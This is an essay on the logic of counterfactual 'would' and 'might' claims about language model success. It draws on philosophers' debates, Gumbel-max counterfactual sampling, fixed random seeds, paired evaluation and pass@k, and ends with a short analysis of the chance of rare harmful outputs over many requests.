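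Schwarz, in *Kocurek on chance and would*, gives a simpler version of the problem. Obviously, if someone ran the model and it succeeded, it would have succeeded. But by the sceptic's reasoning this is false, because there would have been a chance of failure, so the model could have failed. Schwarz thinks Hájek can avoid this by starting from the actual chance that the model fails if someone runs it. Before the run, that chance is 0.1, while the chance of failure given that someone runs the model *and it succeeds* is 0. The chance condition Hájek now favours works this way, since it uses the conditional chance shortly before the run.

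In a comment on Schwarz's post, Kocurek accepts that the sceptic could use this premise, but he thinks the argument still goes wrong in the same place. The dilemma therefore shows only that the sceptical argument needs more careful wording. To refute Hájek's position, Kocurek also has to explain why the repaired argument fails.

### Truth and settled truth

He explains this by distinguishing two standards for a good argument. An argument preserves truth if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are true. It preserves settled truth if its conclusion has chance 1 whenever all its premises have chance 1.

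"The run will succeed, and there is a chance it won't" can be true, since the run may succeed tonight despite its present chance of failure. But it cannot be settled true, because if success has chance 1, there is no chance of failure. This explains why it is fine to say that Alice *thinks* that the run will succeed and that there is a chance it won't, but odd to say that she is *certain* of both.

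Kocurek gives the same account of "it would succeed" and "it could fail". They can both be true, but they cannot both be settled. This is how the principles in the sceptical argument fare on his theory:

| Principle | Preserves truth? | Preserves settled truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance Ensures Could | Yes | Yes |
| Clash | No | Yes |
| A chance of failure makes "would succeed" false | No | No |

If we care about truth, the argument fails because clash is not correct. If we care about settled truth, both premises are correct, but the conclusion does not follow. The premises imply that "it would succeed" and "it would have a chance of failure" cannot both have chance 1. The sceptic infers that, since the chance of failure is settled, "it would succeed" must be false. But it follows only that "it would succeed" has a chance below 1, which may be as high as 0.9.

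The same distinction resolves the dilemma. If we care about truth, Distribution fails in the unusual case the argument relies on. When we suppose that a run succeeds, its chance of success becomes 1, so it is not true that there would still be a chance of failure. If we care about settled truth, Could-Closure fails. The 0.9 model could succeed, but it doesn't follow that it could have no chance of failing.

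Boylan isn't convinced that this explains everything. People might be able to know a claim that cannot be settled true, and it would then be unclear why they can't assert it. Kocurek may therefore also need something like DeRose's explanation to connect what has chance 1 with what people are willing to say.

### Imaging

Kocurek uses imaging, a method David Lewis described in 1976, to work out the chance that a counterfactual is true. Every world has a closest world in which the antecedent is true. We suppose the antecedent by moving each world's probability to that closest world. A world in which the antecedent is already true is closest to itself, so its probability stays where it is.

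Suppose that there is a 0.2 chance that someone will run the 0.9 model before a deadline. We can divide the possibilities into four worlds:

| World | What happens | Chance | Closest world with a run | Chance after imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Run, patch works | 0.18 | w1 | 0.90 |
| w2 | Run, patch fails | 0.02 | w2 | 0.10 |
| w3 | No run | 0.72 | w1 | 0 |
| w4 | No run | 0.08 | w2 | 0 |

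Imaging moves the 0.72 from w3 to w1 and the 0.08 from w4 to w2. After that, success has a chance of 0.90. For Kocurek, a counterfactual is true at a world when its consequent is true at the closest antecedent-world. "If someone ran the model, it would succeed" is therefore true at w1 and w3, whose original chances also add up to 0.90. This holds in general:

ch(if A, would C) = ch(C || A)

where ch(C || A) is the chance of C after imaging on A. So "there is a 0.9 chance that it would succeed" and "it would have a 0.9 chance of success" are true in the same circumstances.

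In this example, the usual formula for conditional probability gives the same answer, because 0.18 / 0.20 is also 0.9. But if the deadline passes and nobody has run the model, w1 and w2 have no chance of being actual, and the formula gives 0 / 0. Imaging still gives success a chance of 0.9, because it moves the chances of w3 and w4, which are now 0.9 and 0.1, to w1 and w2.

Schwarz objects that this assumes counterfacts, since every world must have a unique world that would be actual if the antecedent were true. Kocurek replies that his theory is compatible with counterfacts but does not assume them, and that he does not favor them. But nobody runs the model in w3 or w4, so it is unclear what makes success the closest outcome in one and failure the closest in the other. If the two worlds match in every ordinary respect, the difference looks like one of Stefánsson's counterfacts. If they differ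 in some ordinary respect, such as the weather, it is hard to see what that has to do with the patch. Kocurek has shown how "would" claims can have intermediate chances without contradiction, but not what makes a particular "would" claim true.

### Fifty runs of a weak model

Kocurek's best argument against the sceptic concerns how confident we should be in "would" claims. Following Moss, he uses a coin that nobody flips, but a weak model works just as well. Suppose a model has only a 0.1 chance of repairing the bug on each run, and nobody runs it. If someone ran it 50 times, and the runs were independent, the chance that they would all fail is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. Someone who knows this should have the following credences:

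| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| If someone ran it 50 times, it would succeed at least once | About 0.995 |
| If someone ran it 50 times, it would have a chance of 1 of succeeding at least once | 0 |
| If someone ran it 50 times, it could fail every time | 1 |

The sceptic has trouble explaining these numbers. Kocurek thinks the sceptic's best theory is that a plain "would" contains an unspoken "with chance 1". "It would succeed at least once" then means the same as "it would have a chance of 1 of succeeding at least once", so nobody could reasonably give the first a credence of 0.995 and the second a credence of 0. Hájek's own condition has the same consequence, because we know the chance of at least one success is less than 1.

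The credences also count against clash. If two claims cannot both be true, a reasonable person's credences in them add up to at most 1. But the credences in "it would succeed at least once" and "it could fail every time" add up to about 1.995. Kocurek's theory allows this because both claims can be true. He can still explain why they seem to conflict, since nobody can be *certain* of both.

A sceptic could reply that people who say they are 99.5 percent confident that the model would succeed really mean that it would have a 99.5 percent chance of succeeding, which the sceptic can accept as true. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett similarly suggested that "it's 50 percent likely that if he had tossed the coin, it would have come down heads" is a loose way of saying that heads would have had a chance of 50 percent.

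Moss argues that this does not account for how people answer questions. If it is false that the coin would have landed heads, "no" should be an acceptable answer to "Would the coin have landed heads?", however people usually express probabilities. She also rejects Hájek's suggestion that people use "would" as shorthand for "would very probably". If we are certain that the weak model would have a 0.995 chance of at least one success, we should be certain that it would *very probably* succeed at least once, but not that it *would*. If one sentence were shorthand for the other, we would expect people to be equally confident in both.

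Kocurek's further example combines two counterfactuals. Here they concern two different bugs that nobody has given to the 0.9 model, with the outcomes assumed to be independent. How likely is it that the model would have repaired the first bug if asked, and that it would have repaired the second if asked? The natural answer is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If each "would" meant "would with chance 1", the answer would be 0. Bennett's suggestion is less help here, because there are two separate suppositions and no single conditional whose consequent could have a chance of 0.81.

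These arguments rely on intuitions about credence, so a determined sceptic can dismiss them. Moss herself notes that stressing "would" can make a low credence seem right even for the 50 runs. But when evaluators say how likely it is that a model would have solved a task, they already reason the way Moss and Kocurek describe. It is better to accept that these statements are about the "would" claim than to treat them all as mistakes or loose talk.

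### What an evaluator can believe

On this view, an evaluator's confidence that a model "would succeed" should equal the model's chance of success, which is 0.9 for the 0.9 model. She does not need a threshold above which "would" becomes true, so she avoids the contradiction about the 299 benchmark tasks. She can be 99 percent confident that the model would solve any given task and still doubt that it would solve all 299.

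But we can learn very little about a model's capability from the truth of "it would succeed." Boylan accepts that a "would" claim can be true however low its chance is, just as a very unlikely prediction can come true. "It would have repaired the bug last Tuesday" may be true of a model with a 0.01 chance of success and false of the 0.9 model. If nobody ran either model that day, no one will ever find out. An evaluator choosing between them should still pick the 0.9 model.

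The bare sentence also doesn't show how confident the evaluator is. She might write "the model would repair this bug" with a credence of 0.9 or 0.999999, and a customer who plans to run the model thousands of times needs to know which.

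## Fixing the random seed

A developer can make a "would succeed" claim definite and easy to check by using a seed-indexed conditional, which includes the source of the random numbers in the antecedent: "If someone ran the model with this prompt, seed, sampler and arithmetic, it would succeed."

Barring hardware faults, only one output is possible once these four things are fixed, so the truth conditions of Stalnaker, Lewis and Hájek all yield the same result. Anyone who has the weights can do the run tomorrow and learn what it would have produced yesterday, whereas nobody can find out how an untossed coin would have landed.

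For one prompt, let S(s) be 1 if the run with seed s succeeds and 0 if it fails. If seeds are 64 bits long, there are 2⁶⁴ of them (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹), and for the 0.9 model, S(s) is 1 for about nine tenths of them. After a failed run, people usually want to know whether a better request would have helped, and before buying a model, they want to know what it can do, rather than the value of S(s) for one seed. Fixing the seed complicates both questions.

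### Replaying the noise under another wording

Suppose the model failed on the bug under the 0.8 wording. Would it have succeeded under the 0.9 wording with the same random numbers? The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a standard method for such questions:

1. Infer the noise, by working out which random numbers could have produced the actual output.
2. Change the input, here by replacing the first wording with the second.
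3. Recompute the output from the new input and the old noise.

This differs from trying the second wording in a new run, because a new run would use new noise. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) both apply the method to language models using a sampler called Gumbel-max. For every token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a separate number from the Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, and adds it to the token's logit. Each draw is computed as −ln(−ln u), where u is an ordinary random number between 0 and 1. The token with the highest total is chosen. At temperature 1, each token's chance of being chosen is exactly its softmax probability.

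In the earlier example, the model has written "The error is in the". Suppose the second wording, which quotes the error message, raises the logit of "loop" from 2 to 3 and leaves the other logits unchanged.

| Token | Noise | Logit, first wording | Total | Logit, second wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| loop | 0.09 | 2 | 2.09 | 3 | 3.09 |
| index | 1.50 | 1 | 2.50 | 1 | 2.50 |
| parser | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |

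"Index" wins under the first wording, but with the same noise, "loop" would have won under the second. If the logit of "loop" had risen only to 2.3, "index" would have won again.

Gumbel-max has a property called counterfactual stability, as Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proved. Suppose the sampler picked token i, and a change of input moves the probabilities of i and of another token j from p_i and p_j to p′_i and p′_j. If

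p′_i / p_i ≥ p′_j / p_j

then the sampler would not have picked j instead. Chatzi and colleagues give an example with two tokens, A and B, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If the sampler picks A, and a change of input would have raised A to 0.7 and lowered B to 0.3, then it would still have picked A.

Pearl's first step is easy if the software kept a record. Chatzi and colleagues save the generator's state before each token and use it to recreate the noise. They need the saved state to restart from the middle of an answer, because the original seed would make the generator begin again with the draws for the first token. Ravfogel and colleagues also handle text that comes without a record. They draw a noise value for each token in the text, then draw values for all the other tokens that are low enough for the observed token to be chosen. These values would produce the same text, but they may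 differ from the noise originally used.

*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) applies this even to student essays, which no sampler produced. The method recovers noise that fits an essay and replays it while a model writes an improved version, so that the new essay resembles the old one to a degree controlled by a setting called β. This is a sensible way to produce teaching examples, but the recovered noise played no part in how the student wrote the original essay.

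Replaying the noise does not guarantee a similar result. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure and loses everything else. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and replayed the noise for the rest. The new story followed the old one closely until the captain reached the island, where Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. The name should have made no difference, but changing it turned a sad ending into a happy one. A change like this can also turn a success into a failure.

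### Three samplers with the same success rates

To see how much depends on the sampler, treat the whole patch as a single choice and suppose there are 100 equally likely noise values, from 00 to 99. The first wording fails on 20 of them and the second on 10. The success rates don't settle which ones. Here are three possible samplers:

- Sampler A fails on 80 to 99 under the first wording and on 90 to 99 under the second.
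- Sampler B fails under the first wording if the first digit is 8 or 9, and under the second if the second digit is 9.
- Sampler C fails on 80 to 99 under the first wording and on 00 to 09 under the second.

| Sampler | Both wordings succeed | Only the first succeeds | Only the second succeeds | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| C | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

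We know that the first wording failed, so only the 20 values in the last two columns matter. The probability that the second wording would have succeeded is

(0.2 − P(both fail)) / 0.2

This is 10/20 = 0.5 for sampler A, 18/20 = 0.9 for sampler B and 20/20 = 1 for sampler C. The failures overlap as much as possible in A, are independent in B, and never overlap in C. Other samplers can give any answer between 0.5 and 1. For two wordings that each succeed half the time, the answer could be anything from 0 to 1. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) proves a similar result for a toy model with one binary input and one binary output.

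An evaluator cannot distinguish these samplers with any number of ordinary runs, because each wording has the same success rate under all three. Ravfogel and colleagues point out more generally that two causal models can imply the same effects for every intervention but different counterfactuals.

When there is only one right output and one wrong one, Gumbel-max behaves like sampler A. The second wording makes the right patch more likely and the wrong one less likely, so by counterfactual stability it never turns a success into a failure, and the answer is 0.5. This result depends on there being only one way to fail. Suppose there are two wrong patches, X and Y, and top-k sampling excludes X under the first wording and Y under the second. The first wording gives the right patch a probability of 0.8 and Y a probability of 0.2, while the second gives the right patch 0.9 and X 0.1. The answer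 for Gumbel-max is then about 0.83. The simple sampler that lays probabilities end to end on a line behaves like sampler C if X comes first and Y comes last, so its answer is 1.

Real patches are many tokens long, so nobody can work out the answer from the success rates or from knowing which sampler was used. Chatzi and colleagues measured how the sampler affects replayed text. They took a model's outputs to 2,000 prompts, made two separate one-token changes to each output, and let the model continue from each change. With Gumbel-max, replaying the original noise kept the new text closer to the original than using new noise did. The effect was weaker with the line sampler.

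A developer can correctly reply that a seed-indexed conditional is still definite because it specifies the sampler. But this dependence on the sampler makes it a poor answer to the customer's question. Suppose a software update replaces sampler A with sampler C. Every success rate stays the same, but the chance that the better wording would have saved that run rises from 50% to 100%.

Beckers offers a much simpler way to find out what the model might have said in reply to a different prompt, which is to run it on that prompt. The answer for the second wording is then 0.9, whatever the sampler. Beckers argues that we should treat a language model as the system it is meant to be, one that picks tokens at random, and ignore how a computer imitates the randomness. On this view, counterfactual stability is an optional bias towards outputs close to the original, which suits some purposes but not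 others. For example, people sometimes explain an output by looking for a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different output, and the bias makes such changes harder to find.

### Morgenbesser's coin

Beckers and the Gumbel-max researchers disagree about whether to hold the noise fixed when we imagine a different prompt. Philosophers have had a similar argument since the 1970s about a case due to Sidney Morgenbesser. Loewenstein's *Morgenbesser's Coin* discusses a version in which Susan is about to start a machine that tosses a fair coin by a truly random physical process. Lucky bets on tails, and his bet has no effect on the machine. The coin lands heads. Most people think it is clearly true that Lucky would have won if he had bet heads.

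The wording of the request is like the bet, and the sampler's random number is like the coin. Suppose sampler A gets its random number from a physical device, and the device produces 85. The first wording fails with 85, but the second succeeds. If Lucky would have won, then by the same reasoning the second wording would have succeeded.

Arif Ahmed argues explicitly for the usual verdict. If something makes no difference to an event, the event would still have happened without it. Lucky's choice of tails made no difference to the toss, so the coin would still have landed heads if he had bet heads. Other defenders, including Jonathan Schaffer and Dorothy Edgington, propose a general rule that we should hold fixed the facts that are causally independent of the antecedent. They need a new rule because the verdict does not follow from David Lewis's ranking of worlds by similarity. Among worlds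 where Lucky bets heads, one where the coin lands heads matches the actual toss, but one where it lands tails matches the actual result of the bet, because he still loses.

Michael Slote, who first reported the case in print, suggested that the usual verdict might be wrong, because the coin might have come up differently if the bet had been different. Phillips (2007), in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, defends this reply by comparing two poker games. In the first, the dealer uses a shuffled deck. Doyle folds, then sees cards that would have given him an unbeatable hand. He is right to think he would have won if he had stayed in, because the order of the deck was already settled. In the second game, a random physical process generates the cards after the betting has begun. Phillips thinks Doyle would now be wrong, because holding all the causes fixed would keep the probabilities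 the same, but not necessarily the cards. We miss this because we are used to coins and cards that are deterministic for practical purposes.

Loewenstein adds an objection to the rule about causal independence. Susan started the machine and the coin landed heads. The claim that it would also have landed heads if Lucky had started the machine instead seems false, since that would have been a different toss. But the chance of heads is one half whoever presses the button, so nothing about the pressing explains why the coin landed heads rather than tails. In that sense, the result is causally independent of who pressed the button, so under the rule we hold heads fixed, which makes the claim true. Jonathan Bennett avoids this by holding fixed only events that come about through the same causal chain as they actually did. Loewenstein considers that ad hoc, because the chain explains only why the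 coin landed at all, not why it landed heads.

The critics' view has an awkward consequence too. Edgington imagines watching a random lottery draw in which a rival wins. If Slote is right, the rival would very probably have lost if Edgington had scratched her nose a minute earlier. Phillips accepts this and calls the remark correct but useless. The view also implies that, when a run under the 0.8 wording fails, the model would probably have succeeded if the engineer had scratched her nose, which is hard to believe. Bennett's rule avoids both this result and the one about Lucky starting the machine. That seems a better reason to accept the rule than Loewenstein's charge is to reject it.

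Under Bennett's rule, the answer for a sampler depends on when and how the random numbers arise. If the device had already produced and stored the number 85 before the request arrived, it would have used the same number for a different wording. If the request triggers the draw, a different request would arguably have triggered a different draw, as a different button press would. The second wording would then have had a 0.9 chance of success, as it does under Beckers's rule.

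An evaluator can avoid the dispute by putting the random seed into the antecedent, as in "If the model had been run with this seed, it would have succeeded." Phillips points out that Doyle can still think something of the same form, that if he had stayed in *and those cards had fallen*, he would have won. Setting the seed in advance also makes the run like the game with the shuffled deck, where both sides agree that the cards would have been the same.

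### Lucky seeds

Claims about capability face a different problem because there are so many seeds to choose from. Harding and Sharadin define a model as having a capability if it reliably succeeds under *some* set of background conditions, and they count the seed among these conditions.

Consider a weak model with a 0.01 chance of fixing each of five bugs, and suppose that its results on different bugs are independent. The share of seeds on which it fixes all five is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. The expected number of such seeds is

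2⁶⁴ × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.8 billion

With any of these seeds, the weak model fixes all five bugs every time. So if an evaluator may pick the seed, the model seems to have the capability, even though it fails on 99% of runs.

With ten bugs, the expected number of perfect seeds is 2⁶⁴ × 10⁻²⁰, or about 0.18, so there is probably no such seed. But this limit comes from the length of the seed, not from the model. With 128-bit seeds, the expected number would be about 3.4 × 10¹⁸. The table shows the largest number of tasks for which we should expect at least one perfect 64-bit seed.

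| Chance of success on each task | Largest number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 421 |

Finding a perfect seed for the five bugs would take about ten billion attempts on average. For two bugs it would take about 10,000, which an evaluator could easily run.

One response open to Harding and Sharadin is that they require success across a range of queries, and a model can't succeed by luck when the range is wide. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a model with a 0.01 chance of adding each pair correctly would not get even half of them right on any of 2⁶⁴ seeds. But they also say that more specific abilities have fewer queries, and the ability to fix one specified bug has only one. A model with a 0.01 chance of fixing that bug would succeed on about one seed in every hundred.

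They also require that success is not a coincidence. Their example is Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries but may only be making lucky guesses. Their definition deals with coincidence by counting only genuine attempts. This excludes a model that produces the right answer while doing something else, but it may not exclude the weak model, which may try to fix the bug every time, nearly always fail, and succeed with a lucky seed. Taken literally, their behavioural test would reject the lucky patch, because a reworded request would usually lead to a different patch. But it would also reject many good patches from the 0.9 model, whose code can vary with the wording too.

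The same gap affects their answer to what they call gerrymandered background conditions, such as a prompt that already contains the solution. They again rely on the requirement that the model is trying. A seed found by searching is gerrymandered in a similar way. Picking one seed in ten billion because it gives the right results puts about 33 bits of information about the solutions into the set-up, and the model can still be trying.

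Their distinction between general and deployment-specific abilities is more helpful. To find out what a model can do in a particular product, they vary only the conditions that users can change and keep the rest as the developer has set them. If a service draws a new seed for each request, the developer has not fixed a seed, so a lucky one is irrelevant. If a product always uses a lucky seed, it can fix those five bugs, but its chance of fixing a sixth is back to 0.01. Harding and Sharadin say something similar about Kevin, who could work for an auctioneer who only shows him vases he has memorised, even if he can't spot forgeries in general.

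This suggests that the background conditions in the general definition should include a way of drawing the seed instead of a particular seed. Harding and Sharadin already want evaluators to specify their test for genuine attempts in advance, and evaluators who need a fixed list of seeds could choose it in advance too. "Reliably" then has to mean that the model succeeds on a large enough share of seeds.

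### What fixed seeds are good for

A fixed seed is useful for debugging. If a failure happens once in a thousand runs, an engineer who saved the seed can reproduce it immediately, inspect each step, and check whether a change to the prompt or the surrounding program prevents it. But the same change may cause failures on other seeds. With sampler C, switching to the second wording repairs all 20 of the failing noise values and breaks 10 that used to work. The engineer should therefore also test the change on new seeds.

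Fixed seeds also reduce the number of runs needed to compare models. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give two models the same noise and compare their scores. Their example is two identical copies of one model. The copies always give the same answer when they share noise, but often disagree when the noise is separate, so an evaluator then needs many runs to see that they are equally good.

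The saving depends on how the two scores vary together. If R₁ and R₂ are the scores, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

variance of R₁ − R₂ with shared noise = variance with separate noise − 2 × Cov(R₁, R₂)

where Cov(R₁, R₂) is the covariance of the scores under shared noise, which is positive if the two tend to succeed and fail together. The same formula applies to two wordings of one request. For the 0.8 and 0.9 wordings, the variance with separate noise is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the difference between them with a standard error of 0.02.

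| Noise | Covariance | Variance of the difference | Pairs of runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | – | 0.25 | 625 |
| Shared, sampler A | 0.08 | 0.09 | 225 |
| Shared, sampler B | 0 | 0.25 | 625 |
| Shared, sampler C | −0.02 | 0.29 | 725 |

Sharing noise can therefore reduce the number of runs needed by nearly two thirds or increase it, depending on the sampler. In one test with multiple-choice questions about computer science, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40 percent fewer samples to compare two small Llama models as accurately as without shared noise. The reduction reached 75 percent for very similar models but disappeared for very different ones. They used Gumbel-max, the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

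Sharing noise does not change the average difference between two models, but it can change how often one beats the other. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show this with three imaginary models and two prompts. Each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and a model wins a comparison if it gives the better answer and the other gives the worse one.

| Model | Chance of better answer, prompt 1 | Chance of better answer, prompt 2 | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
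|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

The first model ranks last with separate noise and first with shared noise. Its average chance of giving the better answer is 0.70, compared with 0.69 and 0.695 for the others, so shared noise gives the more sensible ranking in this example. A win rate depends on how the evaluator pairs the runs, just as the answer about the failed run depends on how the sampler pairs the outcomes of the two wordings.

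A success rate does not depend on the pairing. If each of N seeds is equally likely, the success chance for a prompt is the average of the seed-indexed results:

success chance = (1/N) × Σ_s S(s)

Samplers A, B and C differ in which noise values fail, but under all three the first wording succeeds on 80 values out of 100 and the second on 90. An evaluator who picks seeds at random and counts the successes therefore estimates the same 0.8 and 0.9 as one who ignores the seeds, while one who always uses the same seed gets only 0 or 1 for each wording.

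## Weakening the claim to "might succeed"

A developer who cannot defend "it would succeed" can make the weaker claim that "if someone ran the model on the bug, it might succeed". Few people will dispute this about the 0.9 model, but it is also true of much worse models. How weak the claim is depends on what "might" means.

### Two readings of "might"

David Lewis at first took "it might succeed" to be the denial of "it would fail", as would/might duality requires. By 1986 he thought that sentences of this kind were ambiguous. Eagle (2007), in *‘Might’ Counterfactuals*, sets out the two readings, which come to this for the model:

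- **Not: would fail.** It is not the case that if someone ran the model, it would fail.
- **Would be possible.** If someone ran the model, it would be possible for it to succeed.

The word "possible" in the second reading needs some limit. Lewis's example is "if I had looked in my pocket, I might have found a penny", said when there was no penny there. The sentence seems false, yet finding a penny in a pocket involves no contradiction. In 1973 Lewis counted this against the second reading. Eagle replies that the relevant kind of possibility depends on the physical facts at the time, including whether there was any chance of a penny being there. For a language model, success is possible in this sense when the success chance is above zero for the given prompt and settings. (A coin tossed forever might land tails every time, as Hájek points out, although the chance of this is zero. The problem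 doesn't arise for a model with a length limit, which can produce only finitely many texts.)

Whether the two readings come apart depends on the theory of "would":

| Theory of "would" | What "not: would fail" requires |
|---|---|
| Lewis | At least one of the closest runs succeeds |
| Stalnaker | The model would succeed |
| Hájek | Success has some chance |

On Hájek's condition, "it would fail" is true only if the chance of failure is 1. Any chance of success therefore makes it false, and the readings agree. On Stalnaker's theory, the first reading is no weaker than the plain "would" claim, so a developer gains nothing by switching to it.

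Lewis needed the second reading because of quasi-miracles. UNIFORM, the imaginary model that ignores its input and picks every token at random, could produce a perfect patch only by a remarkable coincidence, so Lewis's account implies that it would fail. "It might succeed" is then false on the first reading but true on the second, because there would still be a tiny chance of success. Eagle objects that Lewis gives no guide to when each reading applies. And if "might" had both readings, "it would succeed, but it might fail" should sound fine on one of them, yet people reject it in almost any setting.

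Eagle also uses degrees of confidence to argue against the first reading. If someone is 90 percent confident that the 0.9 model would succeed, then under duality they can be only 10 percent confident that it might fail. But anyone who has seen its failed runs is certain that it might fail. The second reading gives the right answer, since the model would certainly have a chance of failing. In a note added in 2010, Eagle says he is no longer convinced by the paper's arguments, but this argument fits what Moss and Kocurek say about confidence in "would" claims.

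Some uses of "might" fit neither reading. Schwarz's *Might counterfactuals* describes a case in which we know that the laws of nature guarantee either that B follows A or that C does, but not which. It seems right to say that if A had happened, B might have happened, and also that C might have. Similarly, suppose a product uses fully repeatable greedy decoding, and its developer knows that it always returns the same patch for this bug, either X or Y, but has not checked which. She can say that it might return X and that it might return Y, although one of them has no chance, because she means only that she does not know which it returns.

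Schwarz is inclined to treat every "might" as a claim about someone's information. A reader's comment on his post gives a reason to doubt this, since people can say "it didn't rain yesterday, but it might have". Similarly, an engineer who knows that a run failed can still say that it might have succeeded. A capability claim needs this kind of "might" because it is about the model, not about what a developer knows. From here on, "it might succeed" means "it would have some chance of success".

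### Everything a model might do

Suppose UNIFORM has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a question has exactly one right answer, ten tokens long. Each token has a chance of 10⁻⁵, so UNIFORM produces that answer with probability (10⁻⁵)¹⁰ = 10⁻⁵⁰. Because this probability is above zero, it is true that UNIFORM might answer correctly. But if it had produced a trillion answers a second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10²⁹ in total, it would almost certainly never have got the question right.

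The same is true of trained models when nothing truncates their probabilities, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. A model might fix the bug, but it might also produce any particular wrong patch, or text unrelated to the bug.

"Would" claims based on a high chance led to a contradiction over 299 benchmark tasks, but "might" claims stay consistent over any number of independent tasks, so adding tasks doesn't reveal how weak they are. A model with a 0.01 chance of solving each task has a 10⁻⁵⁹⁸ chance of solving all 299. That is above zero, so the model might solve them all. Judging models by whether they might succeed can also put a worse model ahead of a better one. If a strong model with greedy decoding always gets a bug fix wrong by one character, it is false that it might succeed, but true that UNIFORM might.

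The claim about UNIFORM could be false on a real computer. If each request starts from a fresh 64-bit seed, a given prompt has at most 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible outputs, but there are 10⁵⁰ ten-token texts, so almost certainly no seed produces the right one. As with lucky seeds, though, this limit comes from the seed's length rather than from the model.

### Settings that remove possibilities

Many samplers set small probabilities to exactly zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the general rule, which in slightly different letters is

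P_trunc(x) = P(x) / Z if x is in the allowed set, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Top-k and top-p (or "nucleus") sampling are two rules for choosing the allowed set. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes two further rules. Min-p sampling keeps tokens that have at least a set fraction of the top token's probability, and epsilon sampling keeps those above a fixed threshold.

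In the earlier example, the model has written "The error is in the", and at temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.665 for "loop", 0.245 for "index" and 0.090 for "parser".

| Rule | Tokens kept | Chance of "index" | Chance of "parser" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | All three | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | loop, index | 0.269 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | loop, index | 0.269 | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | All three | 0.245 | 0.090 |
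| Epsilon, threshold 0.1 | loop, index | 0.269 | 0 |

"It might write 'parser' next" is true under two of these settings and false under the other three. Temperature can also affect which words are possible once truncation is on. With top-p at 0.8, the sampler keeps "loop" and "index" at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, "loop" alone has a probability of 0.867, so "index" becomes impossible if the software applies temperature before top-p.

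Truncation makes "it might succeed" false for a whole answer only if every successful answer contains at least one token that is excluded at its position. A model that cannot write "parser" here might have begun the sentence differently and still found the error.

This is not a problem for Harding and Sharadin, who treat the sampling procedure as a background condition. On their view, a model keeps a capability when someone turns on top-k sampling, provided it would succeed reliably under some other setting. But a developer who says only that the model "might" succeed has to name the decoding settings.

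### When one success is enough

"Might" is the right claim when a single occurrence matters. One harmful answer can do damage even if a million others were safe. In a search whose answers can be checked, one correct answer is enough, because the developer can discard the rest. In both cases, the useful measure is the probability of at least one occurrence over a given number of runs.

If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

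pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Model | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 model | 0.9 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| Weak model, p = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.634 | 0.99996 |
| UNIFORM, ten-token answer | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁹ | 10⁻⁴⁸ | 10⁻⁴⁷ |

All three models might succeed, but the table shows how they differ. The weak model needs 100 runs on average to produce its first success, yet a developer who can test patches automatically could still get good use out of it. No amount of searching would make UNIFORM useful.

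However, the check has to be reliable. Suppose that on each run the weak model has a 0.01 chance of producing a correct patch and a 0.02 chance of producing a wrong one that the tests fail to catch. If the developer keeps the first patch that passes, it will be wrong two times out of three. More runs raise the chance that some patch passes, but not the chance that the first passing patch is correct.

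The same formula applies to rare harm. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain harmful output, then over three million requests the expected number of harmful outputs is three, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^3,000,000, or about 95 percent. Over one million requests the expected number is one, but the chance of at least one is only about 63 percent, because some sets of a million requests contain several harmful outputs and others contain none.

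Real requests differ in how likely they are to produce a harmful output, and the risk may be concentrated in a few of them. When the individual chances are small, the chance of at least one harmful output depends mostly on their sum. If 3,000 of the three million requests each carry a one-in-a-thousand chance and the rest carry none, the sum is again three and the chance of at least one harmful output is still about 95 percent.

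Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a single run can miss. They gave small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no tricks to get around safety training. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

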